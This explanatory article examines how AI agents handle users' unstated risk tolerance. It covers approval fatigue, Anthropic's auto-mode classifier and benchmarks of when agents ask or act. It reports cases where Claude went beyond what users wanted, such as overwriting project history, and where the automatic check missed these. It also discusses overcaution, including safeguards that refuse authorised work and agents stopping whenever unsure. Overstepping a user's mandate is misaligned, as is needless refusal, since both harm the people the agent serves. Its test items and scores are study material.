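| Portfolio | After thirty years | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $103,000 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | $148,000 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | $174,000 | 44.4% |

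Moving from the aggressive portfolio to the moderate one reduces the final sum by 15% and the maximum loss by about 12 percentage points. Moving from the moderate portfolio to the conservative one reduces the final sum by another 30% and the maximum loss by a further 18 points, so each point of protection costs more than in the first move.

These returns are hypothetical and depend on the years used. In a period when bonds did badly, the conservative portfolio would have given up more return, while a long slump in shares could have made it the best of the three. The figures indicate the size of the trade-off, but the saver still has to decide whether to accept it.

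### Approving without reading

A coding agent can be cautious by asking for approval before every command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of these requests, and the company later gave a figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't a bad sign in itself. But people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue.

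Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

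Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own code, so real users may be more careful. But the drop during a session is what one would expect from fatigue, and real users start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips the requests.

At these rates, an approval is very weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous. If people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approved command still has about a 0.9% chance of being dangerous. An agent is therefore mistaken if it treats the click as informed consent, as is a developer who counts it as human oversight.

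Needless requests also make the necessary ones less useful. Suppose one command in a thousand would destroy a database that takes 80 hours to rebuild. If the user catches 17% of dangerous commands, each request saves an average of 49 seconds of rebuilding. If needless requests lower that rate to 5%, each one saves only 14 seconds. The downside of asking about a trivial edit therefore includes making the user less attentive, which a simple value-of-information calculation leaves out.

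People seem to consider a whole plan more carefully than a single action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to carry out individual actions. Some of those rejections must be about style or method rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. This is another reason to agree on a mandate for the whole job instead of asking before each step.

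Letting software handle the approvals also has drawbacks. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

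In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose that an agent stop only when it lacks a required detail, can't confirm the current state of the system, or needs approval for a high-impact step. It must then name what is missing and ask for it, run one limited check, or hand the task to a person. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, their safeguards blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions, but only 75–92% of the authorised scenarios remained usable. They accept that refusing legitimate requests is a failure and argue that developers can adjust the balance.

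### Three meanings of "cautious"

Some of the confusion about playing safe comes from the word "cautious", which can describe an action whose results vary little, an action the agent can undo, or no action at all. These meanings often lead to different choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues define risk aversion by the first, as a dislike of variable outcomes. OpenAI's rules for agents emphasise the second, a preference for steps the agent can reverse. An agent that stops whenever it is unsure follows the third.

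| Choice | Results vary little | Easy to undo | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave savings in a current account for a month | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lock them into a five-year fixed deposit | Yes | No | No |
| Buy a share fund that the owner can sell any day | No | Yes | No |
| Leave the only copy of a thesis on a failing disk | No | No | Yes |

Undoing a decision also doesn't necessarily undo its results. The owner of the share fund can sell it tomorrow, but only at tomorrow's price, which may be lower. A saver can leave a money-market fund at any time, but after twenty years they can't get back the growth they missed. An agent that checks only whether it can reverse its last command will overlook both losses.

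As with the cancelled flight, delay can be the riskiest choice. Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to find them better insurance, then leaves for ten days without a phone. Their current policy runs out that night, and the agent hasn't found a replacement it is sure they would like. It can renew the old policy and cancel later for a fee of 25. If there is a 40% chance that the owner will want to cancel, the fee averages 10.

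Waiting leaves the house uninsured for ten days. If the chance of a serious fire or flood in that time is 1 in 10,000 and the damage would be 200,000, the average loss is 20. A risk-neutral owner would want the agent to renew, and a risk-averse owner would want it even more. The agent doesn't need to know which kind of owner it has, and it can let the owner choose a new policy when they get back.

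## How to test an agent's handling of unstated risk tolerance

The homeowner's agent was easy to judge because renewing the policy suited every likely owner. Most cases are harder. If an agent puts 60% of someone's savings into shares, a tester can't call that right or wrong without knowing how the person feels about losses, and the person never said. The outcome doesn't settle it either, since a reckless investment can do well. The tester can instead check whether the agent's behaviour changes when the stakes change, use a principal whose preferences are already known, or assign penalties to questions and mistakes and add them up.

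### Changing one thing at a time

Testers know that an agent should hesitate more before permanently deleting a file than before moving it to the bin, even if they can't say how cautious it should be overall. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) builds on this idea with 156 short scenarios, each containing an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Most tests don't distinguish between asking for permission and asking for a missing fact.

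The test centres on 48 matched pairs of scenarios, with each pair designed to differ in one respect. Twelve pairs vary whether the user requested the action, twelve how serious a mistake would be, twelve whether the user can undo it, and twelve whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes to remove a thumbnail image. The image stays in the bin for 30 days in one version and is permanently deleted at once in the other.

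Ten models each judged every scenario five times. In the table, "agreement" is how often a model chose the same response as most human labellers. The next three columns show how much less often it acted, in percentage points, when the user hadn't requested the action, when the stakes were higher, and when the action was irreversible.

| Model | Agreement | Not requested | Higher stakes | Irreversible |
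|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 93 | 0 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 87 | 15 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 85 | 47 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 78 | 65 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4% | 100 | 60 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 88 | 40 | 63 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 88 | 42 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 92 | 42 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 88 | 60 | 17 |
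| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 90 | 53 | 17 |

Whether other people would see the result made little difference. The model that agreed most with the labellers, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, didn't change its decision in any of the twelve pairs where the stakes changed. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that only matches certain words and phrases. It agreed with the labellers 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the models, but changed its decision in only 9 of the 48 pairs. A high agreement score is therefore poor evidence that an agent responds to risk.

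The figures for stakes and reversibility are rough because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Excluding those 13 pairs lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's measured response to higher stakes from 42 points to 12 and raises Claude Opus 4.8's from 65 to 100.

Most of these models responded to the stakes far more than the agents in UnderSpecBench did, perhaps because they were judging an action rather than carrying one out. When Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to complete with simulated tools, all ten asked for permission less often than they had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 32.5% to 20.0%. A tester should therefore watch agents act, although the cause of the drop is unclear because the models also had to devise their own actions instead of judging a proposed one.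 The wording of the test matters too, since equivalent ways of presenting the choice changed how often a model acted by between 4 points (Claude Opus 4.8) and 52.5 (GPT-OSS-20B).

Three of the models were also tested on a version with a written policy that determined the right decision, and they were 97–100% accurate. Models can evidently follow a rule about when to ask, which is encouraging for developers who want to set the risk level themselves.

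A matched pair shows only the direction of a change. An agent that acts in 100% of low-stakes cases and 95% of high-stakes ones passes, though it may still be far too bold. A better test uses stakes at which every reasonable principal would want the same thing. In the earlier example, the file has a 1.5% chance of being wanted, and a correct deletion is worth 1. If a wrong deletion costs 10, anyone who weighs losses up to about six times as heavily as gains wants the file deleted. If it costs 500, anyone who weighs losses at least a seventh as heavily as gains wants it kept. The agent should delete the file in the first case and keep it in the second, and the tester doesn't need to know whose file it is. At a cost of 50, the answer depends on the owner, so the tester should check whether the agent asks about risk.

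### When human labellers disagree

Three computer science students labelled the scenarios for Pochampally. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, two of the three agreed on 70, and all three differed on 7. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.543 on whether to act and 0.437 on which of the four responses to choose.

Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, although researchers usually treat it as error. A bold student and a timid one would want different things from their own agents, and the students were judging on behalf of an unnamed user, so their labels may reflect their own attitudes to risk as well as their reading of the instruction. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one student 53% of the time and with another 78%, but the models ranked in much the same order whichever student's labels one used. A tester could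 learn more by asking labellers to rate their own risk tolerance, then checking whether the bolder ones approve more actions.

Majority labels can also hide the effect a tester is looking for. In the stakes pairs, most students would have held back in 90% of the low-stakes versions and in all the high-stakes ones, so higher stakes could shift the majority toward holding back in only the remaining 10% of pairs.

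### A principal the tester knows

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-FinRe*, avoided labellers by estimating the preferences of real people. Ten participants answered a questionnaire modelled on suitability rules, then invested in a simulation with ten American stocks and 30 days of real prices. The researchers assumed that each person scores a stock *s* as

$$U_s=\mu_s-a\,\sigma_s^2-b\,D_s$$

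where *μ* is its average return over the past week, *σ*² the variance of that return and *D* its largest fall from a peak, all measured relative to the other stocks. The numbers *a* and *b* are the person's sensitivity to volatility and to losses. People don't always pick the stock with the highest score, so the chance of picking *s* is

$$P(s)=\frac{e^{U_s}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

When two stocks' scores differ by one point, the person picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Wang and colleagues chose the values of *a* and *b* that made each person's actual choices most probable, with a penalty for extreme values. This method treats one odd purchase mostly as noise, so it barely changes the estimate.

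The language models read a scripted interview in which the client conveyed their attitude in everyday language, but they never saw *a* or *b*. They also received market data, the client's earlier choices and suggestions from three invented advisers, and then ranked the ten stocks. One score compares the ranking with the client's estimated preference (1 is ideal), and another is how often the model ranked the client's actual choice first.

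| Model | Fit to estimated preference | Actual choice ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 50% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 0.92 | 54% |
| Random ranking | 0.73 | 10% |

A test that only rewarded predicting the client's next purchase would have ranked Qwen2.5 and XuanYuan3, a model trained on financial text, highest, even though they fit the client's estimated preference slightly worse than the other models did. Access to the client's history improved GPT-5.2's fit to that preference but worsened the fit of Qwen2.5 and XuanYuan3, apparently because they copied the client's mistakes.

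Preference and behaviour are not fully separate here, because the preference is estimated from the same behaviour, including any habits the client regrets. Participants rated written summaries of their estimated attitudes 7.8 out of 9 for accuracy on average, which is reassuring, though people may also accept a description because it flatters them. A model could also score well without understanding the client. One of the three advisers already ranked stocks by the client's estimated preference, so the model could just follow that adviser. It could also favour stocks with high recent returns, since Llama-3.3-70B's rankings matched recent returns and the estimated preference almost equally well.

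A tester who invents the person the agent acts for can set that person's preferences instead of estimating them. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented phone user, Jordan Avery, with 3,051 past activities in 26 apps, and gives agents 130 vague requests. The agent could work out some of the missing details from Jordan's history and could learn the rest only by asking. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven agents, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that only Jordan could supply, and the other agents asked for at most 26%.

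The details concerned things such as restaurants and seats. A tester could give Jordan a risk attitude in the same way, but it would be harder to decide what the history reveals. When the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, Ning and colleagues edited the history until the evidence was clear. Evidence of risk attitudes is usually weak or mixed, so a test that removed such evidence would be too easy.

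### Whether simulated users answer as people do

When the principal is invented, testers usually have another language model answer the agent's questions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in as many as 77.8% with simulated users, who volunteered more information and complained less. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people did, while a model trained to imitate users did so in 3.0%.

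In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the user simulator changed one agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The agent's results with simulated users also predicted its results with real American participants less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. It succeeded in 39.4% of tasks with the first group and 50.6% with the second.

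For risk tolerance, it matters even more that simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents built on Llama-3.3-70B played a foraging game with predators. Their average risk preference was close to that of human players, but its standard deviation was 0.19, compared with 0.33 for people. If the harm from misjudging someone grows with the square of the error, an agent that treats everyone as average does about three times as much harm to the real group as to the simulated one. Testing with these simulated players would therefore make a single default look better than it is. The simulated players had no personal descriptions, and adding some might widen the spread.

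Longer descriptions of a person don't reliably make a model answer as that person would. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) examined models that answered survey questions on behalf of real participants. They separated each answer into the average for that question and the person's deviation from it. Most of the stable variation in these deviations was specific to the question. For example, someone might be bolder than most about sport but not about money. The models captured about a tenth of this variation, while the person's own earlier answers captured 58%. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer was more accurate than using the model.

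Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got better results with 500 participants in the German survey that Dohmen and colleagues used. When the best models were given hundreds of each person's answers, their predictions for other questions had a correlation of 0.59 with the real answers. That would be enough to pick the higher-scoring of two people about 70% of the time, but few people who use agents have answered hundreds of survey questions.

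Simulated users are still useful for checking whether an agent acts on an attitude it has learned, because the tester knows exactly what that attitude is. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. A simulated user should also sometimes hesitate or give a different answer later, as the real people in Bakshi and colleagues' retest data did. Testers shouldn't rely only on the simulator's feedback to evaluate the agent. According to *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), three existing sets of checks failed to detect a simulated user that gave one agent unfairly favourable feedback.

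### One price for questions and mistakes

Agents that ask too much and agents that guess too much make different errors. Pochampally advises against a single score because it hides these differences, and doesn't estimate how serious each error is. But anyone ranking agents or choosing one has to weigh the errors against each other, and it is better to do so openly.

Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks, 20 of them high-stakes. When it guesses the principal's risk tolerance, it is wrong 30% of the time. A wrong guess carries a penalty of 50 in a high-stakes task and 2 in any other. Asking the principal carries a penalty of 3 and always gets a correct answer.

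- An agent that always asks pays 100 × 3 = 300.
- An agent that never asks loses 20 × 0.3 × 50 = 300 on the high-stakes tasks and 80 × 0.3 × 2 = 48 on the rest, for a total of 348.
- An agent that asks only when the stakes are high pays 20 × 3 = 60 for questions and loses 48 on the other tasks, for a total of 108.

The ranking depends on the cost of a question.

| Cost of a question | Always ask | Never ask | Ask only at high stakes |
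|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 348 | 58 |
| 3 | 300 | 348 | 108 |
| 5 | 500 | 348 | 148 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 348 | 448 |

The average loss from guessing is 0.6 in a low-stakes task and 15 in a high-stakes one. The agent should therefore always ask if the penalty for a question is below 0.6, ask only at high stakes if it is between 0.6 and 15, and never ask if it is above 15. Since people value their time differently, a tester should publish the totals for a range of penalties instead of picking one.

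Counting questions would miss most of this. An agent that asked 20 questions at random would ask as often as the selective agent, but its total would be about 338 instead of 108.

Unreliable answers also change the ranking. If the agent always follows the answers it gets and 16% of them are wrong (roughly the error rate worked out earlier for the American household survey), the selective agent's total rises to 268. The total for always asking is then about 486, which is higher than for never asking. A question in a high-stakes task is now worth 7 instead of 15.

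Some existing tests lower an agent's score for asking questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an assistant 1 point for identifying what the user meant, subtracts a small amount for every token it writes, and penalises unhelpful questions. It then compares the assistant's score with that of a reference strategy. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) tests agents that search for an object, and each question reduces the score for a successful search. But in both tests every failure counts the same.

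That can rank the wrong agent first. If the example used the average loss of 11.6 for every wrong guess, the total loss would still be 300 for always asking, but it would be 348 for never asking and 338 for asking only at high stakes. The agent that always asks would come first, although it wastes 80 questions on tasks where little can go wrong.

To score an agent by how bad its mistakes are, the tester still needs to know the person's actual risk tolerance, because otherwise nobody can tell which guesses were wrong. The penalty for each mistake should also reflect that tolerance, because too much risk and too little may not be equally bad for the same person.

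### What no test yet measures

No published test appears to measure whether an agent can infer a particular person's risk attitude across several areas of life. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in breadth, covering money, computing resources and realistic scenarios from different fields, but it measures the models' own attitudes, including when they choose for a human they know nothing about. Five of nine models were more cautious for a human than for themselves. Kimi K3, for example, valued a gamble worth 10 tokens on average at 9.6 for itself and 7.8 for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for both.

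Mikaelson and colleagues also give testers a reason to vary the stakes widely. They found that Claude Sonnet 5's discount for risk grew from about 10% to 24% as the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million. An agent that handles small sums as its owner would like may therefore be too cautious with a pension.

Other tests each cover part of the problem. Wang and colleagues estimated real people's risk attitudes, but only toward stocks. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) had two small models infer the attitudes of 400 invented people, but only in economic tasks. Ross and Lo's measure of feature concentration can show that advice depends almost entirely on one stated answer, but not what an agent does without one. Results from one domain can't replace tests in the others because attitudes can vary by domain, as *Pure Risk* (2026) also notes.

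A better test would measure real volunteers' attitudes to risks with money, travel and files, then repeat the questions some months later to see how stable the answers were. The agent would make decisions for each volunteer in all three areas, using records the volunteer had agreed to share, and could ask questions first. Its score would be the value of each decision to that person, minus a penalty for any questions it asked. Researchers should also score a simple rule that assumes everyone has the average attitude in each area, because most people are moderately cautious and an agent could do well without having learned anything about the person it was working for.
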